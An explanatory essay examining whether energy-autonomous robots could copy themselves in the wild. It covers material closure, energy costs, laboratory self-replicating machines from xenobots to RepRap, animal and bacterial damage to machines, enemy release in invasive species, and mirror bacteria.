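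The weight of 100 tons was partly a guess. The team chose it because it was roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and because it lay between the figures in earlier studies. Their estimates for the machinery added up to between 63 and 146 tons. They called these numbers crude, but concluded that they had "at least tentatively demonstrated" that the design was feasible. The lower total excludes the three tons they provisionally allowed for making electronics.

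The team planned to develop the technology in four stages. In the third, robots would make all their parts from metal bars and sheets. In the last, which the team expected to be the hardest, they would start from ordinary soil and ore, as robots breeding in the wild would have to.

### The arithmetic of imports

Writers often cite the study for the claim that such a factory could make 90 to 96 per cent of itself. The figure comes from earlier work on space factories that made other products, not copies of themselves. Freitas and Gilbreath thought a factory could in principle make all of itself, but suggested that importing the last 5 or 10 per cent might be cheaper.

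The imports soon add up. If a system makes a fraction c of each copy by mass, and a copy weighs m, then n doublings from a single ancestor require imports of

(1 − c) × m × (2ⁿ − 1)

At 96 per cent closure, each 100-ton copy needs 4 tons from outside. Ten doublings produce 1,023 new copies, which need 4,092 tons, about 41 times the original seed's weight. At 90 per cent closure, the same copies would need 10,230 tons. Ten more doublings at 96 per cent would bring the total to about 4.2 million tons. Imports grow as fast as the population, so whoever supplies them would have to double deliveries each time the population doubled.

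A stockpile only postpones the problem. In July 2026 Peter Marinko, a metallurgist who had worked in industrial process engineering, published *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* on the space blog Centauri Dreams. Alex Tolley, a reader, replied by proposing a mother factory that would travel from star to star with a store of the parts it couldn't make. In a second article, *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), Marinko liked the idea but said Tolley had conceded his point, since the stock would still limit the number of copies. With 400 tons in store and 4 tons needed per copy, the limit is 100 copies, and a doubling population would run out during its seventh doubling.

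Salvage wouldn't help much either. Robots could move chips from dead robots into new ones, but that would only replace the robots that died. To increase in number in the wild, they would have to find extra chips, which in practice means finding things people have made.

### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

Percentages by mass understate the problem. A processor weighs a few grams, so a one-tonne robot that made everything except its processor would have more than 99.999 per cent closure by mass but still couldn't produce a working copy. Marinko argues that the missing few per cent are the hardest items to make, and names semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and wire insulation. He also includes furnace linings, which most discussions omit.

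He was writing about probes that copy themselves on asteroids, so some of his objections are weaker on Earth. He points out that miners concentrate ore with the help of gravity, water and air, which asteroids lack but a robot on Earth would have. He also worries about how machines would age on a voyage of tens of thousands of years, which a robot in a forest wouldn't need to make.

A self-copying robot would need a way to make computer chips wherever it operated. Marinko calls a modern chip factory arguably the most complex thing humanity has built, with tens of thousands of specialised inputs. Abelard Lindsey, a reader with experience in the industry, agreed that making chips was by far the biggest hurdle, and Marinko admitted he had no solution.

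A self-replicating robot could use vacuum tubes instead of chips. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* reports that the engineer Alex Ellery has examined a self-replicating probe that relies on electric motors and vacuum tubes. Tubes are much easier to make than chips, but they are large and unreliable. In his lectures, von Neumann estimated that for a computer with 5,000 tubes to run for seven hours between errors, each tube could fail only about once in ten trillion operations. He thought that real tubes were less reliable than this. A robot that has to recognise plants and steer round trees would need a far more capable computer, though tubes might be enough for a simple machine that stays in one place.

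Bearings are hard to make because their steel has to be very clean. Marinko explained that a speck of oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across can start a crack in a bearing under constant load. Randy Chung, another reader, suggested starting with crude tools and using them to make better ones, as people did. He said a factory that grew by 1 per cent a day would double in about 70 days. Marinko accepted that such a sequence of tools might exist, but pointed out that nobody had counted the steps. He added that a factory that has to import 1 per cent of itself stops growing when the imports stop, however fast it grew before.

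Making furnace linings takes high temperatures, which people produce in furnaces that already have linings. Tolley and another reader suggested melting metal without a container, using an electric coil to heat it and a magnetic field to hold it up. Marinko conceded that this would work for melting nickel-iron from asteroids. However, the floating metal radiates heat from its whole surface, and the method doesn't help with extracting metal from oxides, which needs a closed vessel that is hot and chemically aggressive inside. Making iron as a powder avoids the melting but still needs long, lined furnaces.

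Making heat-resistant furnace linings looks like a smaller obstacle on Earth than Marinko suggests. People smelted iron in clay furnaces for about three thousand years, and clay is common. NASA's factory had a kiln for making its own heat-resistant parts. Lindsey reported a friend's estimate that engineers could develop linings for use in space within a decade or two, which Marinko thought was fair.

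Almost all wire insulation is plastic, which depends on a petrochemical industry. Glass, ceramics and mica also insulate, but Marinko says that they are brittle and heavy and need quite different equipment to apply to fine wire. The NASA design proposed aluminium wire wrapped in spun basalt thread, though only as a box on a flow chart. Chung suggested embedding metal conductors in baked ceramic powder. Other readers pointed out that space contains plenty of carbon from which to make plastics, and Marinko accepted the correction but added that a probe would still have to concentrate it. On Earth, plants have already concentrated carbon, so a plant-eating robot would get it from its food, though it would need a small chemical works to turn it into plastic.

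Two readers replied more generally that life already copies itself all over the Earth, so machines should be able to as well. Marinko answered that life does so by accepting enormous error, losing most of its offspring and taking billions of years, whereas a probe has to build to exact tolerances within decades. This answer is weaker for robots in the wild, which have no deadline and could tolerate losing most of their offspring. But they couldn't give up precision so easily, because a motor with a badly made bearing seizes up.

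The exchange was in blog posts and comments, and neither side produced a full, quantified account of the processes involved. Marinko has begun one, which he calls Project Hephaistos. His argument about chips is strong because even his critics accept it, but his arguments about linings and insulation are weaker because alternatives are known.

### What a copy would cost in plants

NASA's study gives a rough idea of how much energy a copy would take. In its table of requirements, the seed factory draws a nominal 1.7 megawatts and makes 100 tons of components in a working year. If it runs around the clock all year, it uses about 540 gigajoules, or 150,000 kilowatt-hours, per tonne. The study's power estimates range from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 150 to 3,600 gigajoules per tonne.

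EATR's makers projected that it would use 3 to 12 pounds of dry vegetation per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a robot would have to burn 200 to 800 tonnes to make a one-tonne copy. EATR's engine would take about 17 months to supply the energy, running at full power day and night with nothing left over for driving, and would burn 400 to 1,500 kilograms of vegetation a day. A solar robot would need about 400 square metres of panels in a sunny place to collect the same energy in a year.

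This figure is probably too high for a robot made largely of steel. Lunar soil is poor ore, and NASA's factory would run entirely on electricity. On Earth, steelworks use roughly 20 gigajoules to make a tonne of steel from good ore, which is the heat in a little over a tonne of dry plants. Making charcoal wastes a lot of the energy in wood, and a small furnace leaks heat, so a foraging robot might need several tonnes of plants for each tonne of plain iron. It would then have to shape the iron and make the copper wire, magnets and electronics. The total for a working robot should be between several tonnes and several hundred tonnes of plants.

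A robot can make at most

P × L / (m × e)

copies in its lifetime, where P is the power it has left after running itself, L is its working life, m is the mass of a copy and e is the energy needed per kilogram. The population can grow only if this number is greater than one. With all of EATR's 12 kilowatts to spare, a five-year life and NASA's energy figure, a robot could make about three and a half one-tonne copies. With the 2.4 milliwatts that EcoBot-III's fuel cells produced at most, a robot would need about 7,000 years to make a single copy weighing one kilogram.

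A robot that lives on flies could not collect enough energy to reproduce. A large furnace-driven or solar robot conceivably could, but it would still have to meet the other three requirements.

### What would make the step valid

Self-feeding robots could copy themselves if engineers added the other three kinds of closure. A single robot probably couldn't carry all the equipment, so the reproducing unit would more likely be a colony, with some machines gathering fuel and others digging, smelting, casting and assembling. The colony would need a design that uses only elements it can find nearby and a controller it can make itself, even if that controller is much cruder than a modern chip. It would also have to build a new colony before wearing out.

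A fair test would be to leave such a colony on open ground with no deliveries or instructions, and count the machines some years later. One copy of the colony wouldn't be enough, because the first colony might have built it from chips and bearings it brought along. The second colony would have to build a third after those parts ran out.

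## Self-copying machines that have been built

Several machines have copied themselves in laboratories and workshops, but none could pass that test. People always supplied the parts, and most of the copying consisted of assembling finished parts. Demonstrations that used simpler parts are therefore better evidence about robots in the wild. The machines below are ordered roughly from those with the most complicated parts to those with the simplest.

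### Frog cells

The most complicated parts anyone has supplied to a self-copying machine are living cells. A xenobot is a ball of about 3,000 cells from an embryo of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. In mild salt water, the cells stick together and grow cilia, tiny hairs that beat to move the ball.

In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (2021), Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues put 12 xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of the cells into piles. Over five days, piles of at least 50 cells could grow cilia and begin to swim. The researchers then moved these offspring to a fresh dish with more loose cells. No offspring formed in dishes without xenobots, so the cells weren't clumping together by themselves.

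Each round took about a week, and each generation was smaller and less numerous than the last, until the offspring were too small to swim. Four of the five trials produced one generation, and the fifth produced two. The researchers then simulated many body shapes and found that a C-shaped xenobot should gather bigger piles. They sculpted some by hand, and three trials with them reached two, three and four generations. A fungal infection cut short the first of these.

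The C-shaped xenobots had round offspring, however, so they didn't pass on the shape that had helped them. They also did little of the work of reproduction, since the cells they pushed together already had what they needed to become a swimming ball. Kriegman and colleagues argue that cells would be easier to supply than mined materials, because one frog can lay thousands of eggs a day and frogs reproduce, but this makes the whole system dependent on frogs.

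### Cubes, trains and Lego

The best-known mechanical demonstration came from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University. In *Self-reproducing machines*, Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams (2005) described simple robots that they and Lipson had made from cubes. The main robot was a stack of four cubes. Each cube was about 10 centimetres across, had two halves that could swivel against each other, and held on to its neighbours with electromagnets. Weiss noted in Science News that each cube also contained a motor and a microprocessor.

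Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes how the stack of four cubes copies itself. The stack bends over and sets its top cube on the table. The other three then pick up new cubes from "feeding stations" and add them to the copy. A robot can't reach over another robot of its own height, so the unfinished copy has to bend and help. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, a copy took two and a half minutes. The researchers restocked the feeding stations, and contacts in the table supplied the power. Later versions went through two generations.

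Lipson's group regards self-replication as a matter of degree. In *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), Zykov explains that a machine should score lower if it makes imperfect copies, needs a lot of outside help or works only in special surroundings. The four-cube robot, for example, could replicate only on its own table. Lipson and his student Bryant Adams had pointed out that even rabbits replicate well in a forest, but poorly in a desert and not at all well in deep space.

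Homer Jacobson, a chemist at Brooklyn College, had done something similar with toy trains in the 1950s. His "organism" was a head car and a tail car parked together on a siding. Other heads and tails circled the main track in no particular order. The parked pair set the points so that a passing head, and then a passing tail, turned into the next siding and made a second organism. The process could repeat until the loose cars or the sidings ran out. The system ran on mains electricity and used cars that Jacobson supplied.

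In 1987, Mitchel Resnick speculated about Lego machines that would build more Lego machines, but thought this might not be feasible for many years, "if ever" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle). Researchers built such machines 14 years later, again from parts that people had made.

All these systems received their parts in a convenient place or along a track, but in the early 2000s Saul Griffith tried parts that arrived at random. *Toward Growing Robots*, a 2018 review, describes his aim as self-assembly with error correction and self-replication. His small electronic tiles drifted on an air table, latched together when they collided, and let go if the match was wrong. A string of five tiles could produce a second string with the same pattern. The design handled some of the disorder that Chirikjian worries about, but every tile still contained its own electronics.

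### Robots that grow from found parts

Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his group worked on robots that grow and repair themselves. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) sets two rules for such a robot. It may get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and it may take in only energy and robot parts.

The Truss Link is a robot part, a bar that weighs 280 grams and can stretch from 28 to 43 centimetres. It contains two motors, a Wi-Fi controller and two batteries, and has a magnet at each end that can attach to other links at almost any angle. The materials for one link cost over $200.

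In the main experiment, six loose links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle then absorbed the star, and the resulting flat shape crawled off a ledge, leaned on an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope. In another experiment, the robot dropped a link with a simulated dead battery and replaced it with one it had found.

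A human operator steered all of this from a keyboard. Folding the tetrahedron was hard, and the team spent 37 attempts adjusting the course while the operator learned the controls. The researchers also ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat shape formed in 44.3 per cent of the runs, but the tetrahedron apparently never did. Wyder and colleagues argue that it would eventually form, since the operator managed to make one. The operator's success shows that the tetrahedron is possible, but random movement might still produce it too rarely to matter.

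The team came closest to copying when a finished robot helped to make another. It stood over a slot in a platform, reached down with its walking stick and lifted a flat arrangement of links until they could join into a tetrahedron. The new robot crawled away after about ten minutes. The team needed 61 trials to find a set-up that worked, and three of the last ten succeeded. The new robot had six links, one fewer than its helper, and would have had to find its own walking stick to become a full copy.

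Each new Truss Link comes with its own charged batteries, so it gives a robot both material and energy, as grass does for a rabbit. Unlike grass, the links don't regrow, so people have to build and charge them.

### The MIT assemblers

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants robots to copy themselves because a single robot takes so long to build a large structure. Suppose a robot builds a cube from small blocks, fetching them one at a time. If the cube's side doubles, the robot needs eight times as many blocks and has to carry each one about twice as far, so the job takes about 16 times as long.

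Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*, calculate that if the number of robots grows in step with the side of the cube, the job takes only eight times as long. If the robots also build bigger robots that can carry many blocks at once, that factor falls to four.

The group built open, lattice-like blocks, 10 centimetres wide, that carry power and data, along with add-on parts such as elbows, wrists and grippers. It also built one robot, which walks over the blocks like an inchworm, but the robot copied itself only in simulation. In 2022 MIT News reported that Neil Gershenfeld, who heads the laboratory, considered a fully autonomous version "still years away".

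Two years later, Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld, in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly*, explained that the magnetic joints had been too weak for the robot to reproduce. They replaced the magnets with solder that melts at a low temperature, and put small heaters behind the joints. This time a real robot built a second one from eight modules. A person handed it the modules one by one, and a central computer sent it instructions over Wi-Fi. When the robot could no longer reach the top of its copy, the copy bent down, as the copy at Cornell had done.

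Each joint took about six minutes to melt and cool. A chain of eight modules has seven joints, so the soldering alone would take about 42 minutes. The two robots then worked together on a small beam, but they didn't build a third robot.

### The printer that makes half its own parts

RepRap, a 3D printer, starts from simpler parts than any of these robots. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath began the project in the mid-2000s. The printer melts plastic thread and lays it down in layers to build solid objects, which can be parts for another printer. In May 2008 the team completed a copy of its first model, Darwin, with plastic parts that the original had printed. The copy then began printing a part for a third machine.

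Darwin printed about half of its own parts, not counting nuts, bolts and washers. The share is much lower with those included. People had to buy the rest, including the motors, circuit boards, metal rods and heated nozzle. They also had to assemble and adjust the machine, load the filament and plug it in. Printing a set of parts took days, and assembly took many more hours of human work.

With this help, RepRap has gone through many more generations than any of the laboratory robots, because owners print parts for other people's machines. Bowyer compares the arrangement to that between flowers and insects, since the printer makes things people want and people help it reproduce. RepRap is a working example of the assisted reproduction Butler described with his clover and bees. Without people, a printer can make plastic parts until the filament runs out, but it cannot produce a second printer.

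### Wooden blocks in a shaken box

The geneticist Lionel Penrose used the simplest parts. He worked on self-copying models in the 1950s with his son, the physicist Roger Penrose. They cut two kinds of wooden block, A and B, with hooks on their sides, and laid them in a row in a narrow box. Shaking the box from side to side made the loose blocks bump into one another but not link up. If the box also contained an A and a B already hooked together, the tilt of this pair made its neighbours hook together in the same order, so a BA pair produced more BA pairs.

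Penrose's linked blocks copied themselves when someone shook the box that held them. Each copy took only a few shakes, and copying could continue until the box ran out of suitable blocks. The blocks had no motors, electronics or program, and their energy came from the shaking. Penrose wanted to show how a simple structure could reproduce, as he thought the earliest living things must have done. The linked blocks could only copy themselves and couldn't cut more blocks.

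### How far this is from ore

| Machine | What one copy needed | Source of energy | Generations | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenobots | At least 50 live frog cells | Stores inside the cells | 1 or 2, and up to 4 from C-shaped parents | About a week |
| Four-cube robot | 4 cubes with motors | Contacts in the table | 2 in later versions | 2.5 minutes |
| Truss Link robot | 7 bars with motors, of which the copy had 6 | Batteries in the bars | No full copy | About 10 minutes for the six-bar robot |
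| MIT robot (2024) | 8 modules | Wired supply | 1 | At least 42 minutes |
| Jacobson's trains | 2 cars | Mains | Until cars or sidings ran out | Depended on which cars came past |
| RepRap | Filament, plus bought motors, electronics and metal parts | Mains | Many, with human assembly | Days |
| Penrose's blocks | 2 wooden blocks | Shaking by hand | Until blocks ran out | A few shakes |

If we count each supplied module as one unit, the Cornell robot has a degree of self-replication of 4 on Chirikjian's measure, and the MIT robot has 8. A xenobot of 3,000 cells would score 3,000, which is far too high, because the cells assemble themselves once something has pushed them together. RepRap scores about 1 if we divide by its most complicated input, the electronics.

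Freitas and Merkle report a plan by the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel for moving from machines that copy themselves using modules to machines that copy themselves using raw materials. He would start with a few complicated parts. After each success, he would double the number of parts, halve the complexity of each one, and make the surroundings more disorderly. A module with a thousand components would need about ten halvings to get down to single components, or about twenty if one component were a chip with a million transistors and we counted each transistor.

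Between 2005 and 2024, the number of modules doubled from four to eight. This overstates the progress, because the parts hardly became simpler. Each MIT module had a motor and a microcontroller, much like each Cornell cube. However, the MIT group was trying to build strong structures quickly, so its robot is a poor guide to how far engineers could get if they aimed for simpler parts. There is still good reason to expect slow progress, as *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications*, a 2020 review, notes that copying gets harder as the modules get finer.

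None of these machines made copies from raw materials such as ore or soil. Even for Penrose's wooden blocks, someone had to fell a tree and saw it. RepRap's usual plastic, polylactic acid, starts as plant sugar, which a factory has to ferment and purify before it can be made into filament.

A RepRap 3D printer can get some of its material from scrap. Joshua Pearce's group at Michigan Technological University developed the Recyclebot, which turns waste plastic into filament, and a RepRap can print many of the parts for one version of it. A person still has to collect, sort and shred the plastic. The filament can be used to make much of the printer's frame, but not its motors or circuit boards.

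### Robots that build robots in factories

Factories already use robots to make robots in large numbers. The Japanese company Fanuc has done this for decades near Mount Fuji, and parts of its factory complex reportedly run for weeks with nobody present. In 2022, ABB opened a factory in Shanghai where robots also help build robots.

Makers of humanoid robots have similar plans. In February 2025 Apptronik and the manufacturer Jabil said that Apptronik's Apollo robots would work in Jabil's factories and might eventually help build more Apollos. In March 2025 Figure announced a factory to build up to 12,000 humanoids a year, where its own robots would do some of the work. Both plans came from companies that sell robots, and both left most of the production to people and conventional machines.

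A robot arm that tightens bolts on another arm does only a small part of the work of copying itself. People still design the robots, choose suppliers, do much of the fiddly wiring, inspect the work and repair the line. Robots don't build the factory either, and other factories, with their own workers, make the chips, bearings, magnets and castings.

Smaller automatic systems have the same gap. *1D Printing of Recyclable Robots* (2017) describes a machine that designs a robot from a description of the behaviour its users want, then folds it from a ready-made strip. The robot comes out ready to use, but it can't fold another robot, and the machine can't make another machine.

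### Power and copying in one machine

No machine has combined energetic autonomy with self-replication. *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, calls xenobots both self-powered and self-replicating, but they aren't energetically autonomous because they don't gather any energy. They live for 10 to 14 days on energy stores from the egg and then fall apart. They also consist entirely of animal cells, so they can't support an argument about robots that contain no animal tissue.

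In his doctoral thesis at the IT University of Copenhagen, Frank Veenstra added solar panels to modular robots as a step towards energy autonomy, and separately demonstrated an automated process for assembling and dismantling such robots. The assembly process was a way to test designs, and the solar robots didn't copy themselves.

Combining the two in a demonstration might not be hard. Each Cornell cube weighed 625 grams. Stacking four of them means raising three cubes by 10, 20 and 30 centimetres, which takes less than 4 joules, ignoring losses in the motors. EcoBot-II used more than twice that much energy to move about in its long trials, so even a fly-eating robot could in principle supply enough to stack a copy, and a small solar panel could do so easily.

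Such a robot would feed and copy itself only until it ran out of cubes. Making the cubes takes far more energy than stacking them. Four cubes weigh 2.5 kilograms, and steelworks use about 50 megajoules to make that much plain steel, more than ten million times the energy needed to lift the cubes into place.

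## Whether anything would prey on robots

The next step of the argument is that animals would not prey on a colony of self-replicating robots left on open ground, because it contains no meat. This is mostly true of animals, which seldom get food from biting a machine, but less true of bacteria. It also leaves out people, who probably destroy more robots than all other animals combined.

### What an attacker would gain

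An attack gives a predator more energy than it costs if

pE > C + D

where p is the chance of catching the prey, E is the energy the predator can digest from it, C is the energy it spends on the attack, and D is the average cost of its injuries. SlugBot's designers faced a similar sum when they chose slugs. For a robot of steel and plastic, E is zero, so an attack always loses energy, however slow and defenceless the robot is. Animals that kept attacking robots would leave fewer offspring than animals that ignored them. No species could come to specialise in robots either, because it would have nothing to live on, and viruses need living cells. In this strong form, the argument predicts that wild robots would escape both today's predators and any that might evolve.

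Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. The closest match is a warning in Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, which Freitas (2000) quotes in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*. Drexler wrote that artificial "plants" with "leaves" no more efficient than the solar cells of his day could out-compete real plants, "crowding the biosphere with an inedible foliage". Being inedible would protect the artificial plants from grazing animals, which would starve as the real plants lost their light.

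Drexler later called the runaway-replicator scenario a myth. According to University of Toronto Magazine, he and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that natural chemicals vary too much for one replicator to feed on everything. That objection applies to machines that eat living things, but artificial leaves powered by sunlight would avoid much of it.

A lack of meat wouldn't protect robots from being eaten, though. Plants contain none, yet Hélène Cyr and Michael Pace estimated in 1993 that herbivores eat about 18 per cent of what plants produce on land and 51 per cent in water. Robots are protected because animals can't digest them, even though their materials contain energy. Polyethylene holds about 46 megajoules per kilogram, more than the 39 that Freitas gives for fat, and iron releases about 7 when it rusts completely. Animals can't use this energy because they lack the enzymes, just as a cow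 couldn't live on grass without the microbes in its gut.

A robot that eats as animals do is partly edible, because it carries food. If EATR had carried 150 pounds of dry hay, that would have fed a cow for about five days. The eight flies in EcoBot-II contained less than a fiftieth of the energy a mouse needs in a day, but a larger robot full of flies or slugs might attract rats. Sewage contains both viruses that infect bacteria and single-celled organisms that eat bacteria, and these could destroy the power supply of a robot that runs on sewage bacteria from inside. A solar robot has none of these problems, so it fits the argument much better than a foraging robot does.

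### Bites without a meal

Animals decide whether to attack something by its size, smell or movement, without working out the energy balance first. They find out afterwards whether it was food.

In 2013 the biologist Gregory Skomal and his colleagues used a torpedo-shaped robot to follow white sharks off Guadalupe Island in Mexico. In about 13 hours of tracking, ten sharks approached the robot 17 times, bumped it 4 times and bit it 9 times, but the robot survived and the sharks got no food. The bites looked like attacks on seals, which white sharks often ambush from below.

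Seabirds mistake small objects for food. Jan van Franeker's group found plastic in the stomachs of about 95 per cent of the fulmars it examined from the North Sea. A bird could also swallow a robot the size of a bottle top, even though it would gain nothing by doing so. Animals might learn or evolve to avoid robots, but that would take many encounters, and the first robots in the wild would be rare.

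Birds often attack drones to defend their territory. By 2016 wedge-tailed eagles had reportedly brought down nine survey drones at one gold mine in Western Australia. In September 2021 the delivery company Wing suspended flights in part of Canberra because nesting ravens were attacking its drones. A year earlier, a bald eagle tore a propeller off a drone belonging to Michigan's environment agency, and the drone fell into Lake Michigan. The agency couldn't tell whether the eagle was hungry or defending its territory.

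Eagles will also attack drones if people reward them with food. Dutch police announced in 2016 that they would use eagles to catch drones, and trainers rewarded the birds with meat. The police gave up the following year because the eagles were expensive and didn't always do what their trainers wanted.

Rodents damage wiring by gnawing on it, which wears down their ever-growing front teeth. In 2011 the network company Level 3 said squirrels had caused 17 per cent of the damage to its cables so far that year, down from 28 per cent the year before. Some American car owners have sued manufacturers over soy-based wire insulation, claiming it attracts rodents. The manufacturers deny this, and rodents also chew petroleum-based insulation.

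German insurers handle roughly 200,000 claims a year for cars whose cables and hoses stone martens have bitten through. The martens do the worst damage when a car carries another marten's scent, so the main reason seems to be rivalry. Keas, the mountain parrots of New Zealand, pull the rubber off parked cars, apparently out of curiosity. Animals also break machines by accident, as in 2016, when a marten touched a high-voltage transformer at the Large Hadron Collider, died, and stopped the collider for several days.

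Undersea cables have been exposed to wild animals for much longer than drones have. In the mid-1980s engineers found shark teeth in an experimental fibre-optic cable off the Canary Islands. They suspected that the cable's electric field had attracted the sharks but couldn't confirm it, and manufacturers began wrapping vulnerable cables in steel tape. The International Cable Protection Committee attributes about 0.5 per cent of cable faults between 1959 and 2006 to fish bites, and none between 2007 and 2014. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most faults.

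Unlike predation, damage of this kind, such as an eagle knocking down a drone, doesn't help the animal raise more young. Foxes that eat rabbits raise more cubs, so plentiful rabbits lead to more foxes. If wild robots multiplied, the eagles, squirrels and martens would not multiply with them, and each robot's risk of attack would probably fall.

### Organisms that live on machines

Some bacteria can feed on iron. In 2012 Dennis Enning and his colleagues described marine bacteria that grew with metallic iron as their only source of electrons. They pass these electrons to sulphate from seawater, which gives them energy and leaves a black crust on the metal. In five months, the bacteria consumed up to 72 per cent of some small iron plates a millimetre thick.

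Other bacteria can digest certain plastics. In 2016 Shosuke Yoshida and his colleagues reported that *Ideonella sakaiensis*, a bacterium from a Japanese recycling site, could live on PET, the plastic used for drinks bottles. It removed 0.13 milligrams per square centimetre per day, or a little under a thousandth of a millimetre of thickness. The researchers used a soft form of PET at 30 °C, and the harder form in bottles breaks down far more slowly. Polyethylene is even more resistant. In a 2020 review of published measurements, Ali Chamas and his colleagues found that high-density polyethylene in the sea lost an average of about 4 thousandths of a millimetre a year.

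At these rates, an unprotected wall three millimetres thick would last for years or centuries if the attack came from one side:

| Material | Conditions | Loss of thickness per year | Time to get through 3 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iron | Iron-eating bacteria in seawater without oxygen | 0.7 mm | About 4 years |
| Soft PET | *Ideonella sakaiensis* at 30 °C | About 0.34 mm | About 9 years |
| Dense polyethylene | In the sea, from all causes including sunlight | About 0.004 mm | About 700 years |

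The first two rates come from laboratory cultures under favourable conditions. Iron-eating bacteria need wet places without oxygen, such as mud or the inside of a pipe, so a robot that stayed dry would escape them. Paint or stainless steel would also help, though a self-copying robot would have to make these materials itself. But bacteria may be able to stop a robot just by pitting a bearing or making a hole in a seal.

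Barnacles, algae and other fouling organisms use a machine only as a place to live, but they add weight and drag. Michael Schultz calculated in 2007 that heavy fouling with shells could raise the power a naval frigate needs at cruising speed by 86 per cent. When Rutgers University's battery-powered glider Scarlet Knight crossed the Atlantic in 2009, swimmers had to clean barnacles off it on the way. Anything that grew on a solar robot's panels would also reduce the energy it collected. Freitas notes that lichens colonise bare stone and can grow up to a centimetre into it, so glass in a damp forest would not stay clean for long.

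Unlike eagles, these organisms would increase with the robots, because more robots would give them more iron or more surfaces to grow on. They are the closest thing an all-metal robot would have to natural enemies. But if the robots could copy themselves within a year or two, as NASA hoped its lunar factory would, they could multiply faster than bacteria destroyed them.

### Species that lose their enemies

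According to the enemy release hypothesis, a species that moves to a new region leaves behind the specialists that fed on it, and the generalists there prefer the local species. The newcomer therefore suffers less damage than its competitors and spreads.

Strong evidence shows that species lose enemies when they move to new regions. In 2003 Charles Mitchell and Alison Power compared records for 473 European plant species that now grow wild in the United States. On average, 84 per cent fewer kinds of fungi and 24 per cent fewer kinds of virus infected each species in America than in Europe. The species that had lost the most fungi and viruses were more often listed as harmful weeds. In the same year Mark Torchin and his colleagues counted the parasites of 26 animal species, from molluscs to mammals. An average species had 16 kinds of parasite at home. It took about three to its new range and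 picked up about four more there, leaving it with less than half its original number.

It is harder to show that losing enemies makes a species spread, because the plants might have become common for other reasons, such as people planting them widely. One of the better tests involved *Clidemia hirta*, a shrub that grows mainly in open places in its native Costa Rica but has invaded forests in Hawaii. Saara DeWalt and her colleagues planted it in both countries and sprayed some of the plants. In the Costa Rican forest, insecticide raised survival by 12 per cent, fungicide by 19 per cent, and both together by 41 per cent. In Hawaii the sprays made little difference, presumably because the plants had few enemies there.

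In 2006, however, John Parker and his colleagues combined 63 field experiments on more than 100 introduced plants and found that native herbivores suppressed them. The plants did better among introduced herbivores, which often came from the same part of the world as the plants. Tina Heger and Jonathan Jeschke reviewed the published tests of the hypothesis in 2014 and found about as much evidence for it as against it. The results depended partly on what the researchers measured. Studies that count enemies tend to support the hypothesis more than studies that compare the invader's performance with that of its neighbours.

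Enemy release also declines over time. In 2010 Mitchell and another group of colleagues found that plants introduced to North America 400 years ago had six times as many kinds of pathogen as those introduced 40 years ago. Native organisms can adapt to a foreign plant fairly easily because its cells are built much like those of native plants. A robot of steel and plastic lacks this similarity, so its release from animals and their diseases should be more complete and last longer than any plant's.

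A robot without predators would not necessarily spread. According to a rough rule that Mark Williamson popularised, about one in ten imported species gets into the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. Later studies found much higher rates for some animals, but many introduced species still die out in places where few enemies attack them, because the climate is wrong or they can't find a mate or enough food. A robot that couldn't make its own bearings would fail for a similar reason, even without predators.

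### Prey that predators can't digest

The nearest biological parallel to an inedible robot is a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It would contain as much energy as an ordinary bacterium, but most enzymes would not fit its molecules.

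*Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024 by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, warned that mirror bacteria could evade viruses, many predators and the antibiotics of rival microbes. It warned that they could also infect people, animals and plants whose immune systems failed to recognise them. The paper compared them to "an invasive species with few natural predators" and recommended that nobody create them. Most of the group had initially been sceptical of the danger.

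Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, set out the ecological argument in more detail. A mirror bacterium would reproduce less than an ordinary one because it could use few of the sugars around it and would have to live largely on nutrients that have no handedness. It would also be less likely to die, because viruses, the most common killers of bacteria, couldn't copy themselves inside it. Single-celled grazers would have trouble finding it by its chemical traces and couldn't digest it if they swallowed it. Drought, heat and competition would still kill it, but the bacteria would spread wherever births outnumbered deaths.

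Some evidence for this comes from mirror molecules that already exist. Cooper and Sweere cite an experiment in which researchers put short pieces of mirror and ordinary DNA into pond water. They could still detect the mirror DNA a year later, while the ordinary DNA lasted only a day. A living cell faces many dangers that a molecule does not, so the experiment shows only that enzymes in the pond had trouble breaking down mirror DNA.

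The main disagreement about predators is how quickly they could adapt. *Mirror Organisms Are Not Immune to Predation*, a forum post that credits the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro as a co-author, argues that predators have a head start. Fats have little handedness and could feed a predator while it adapted to the rest of its prey. Some bacteria can already live on mirror glucose, and many organisms have enzymes that convert amino acids from one mirror form to the other.

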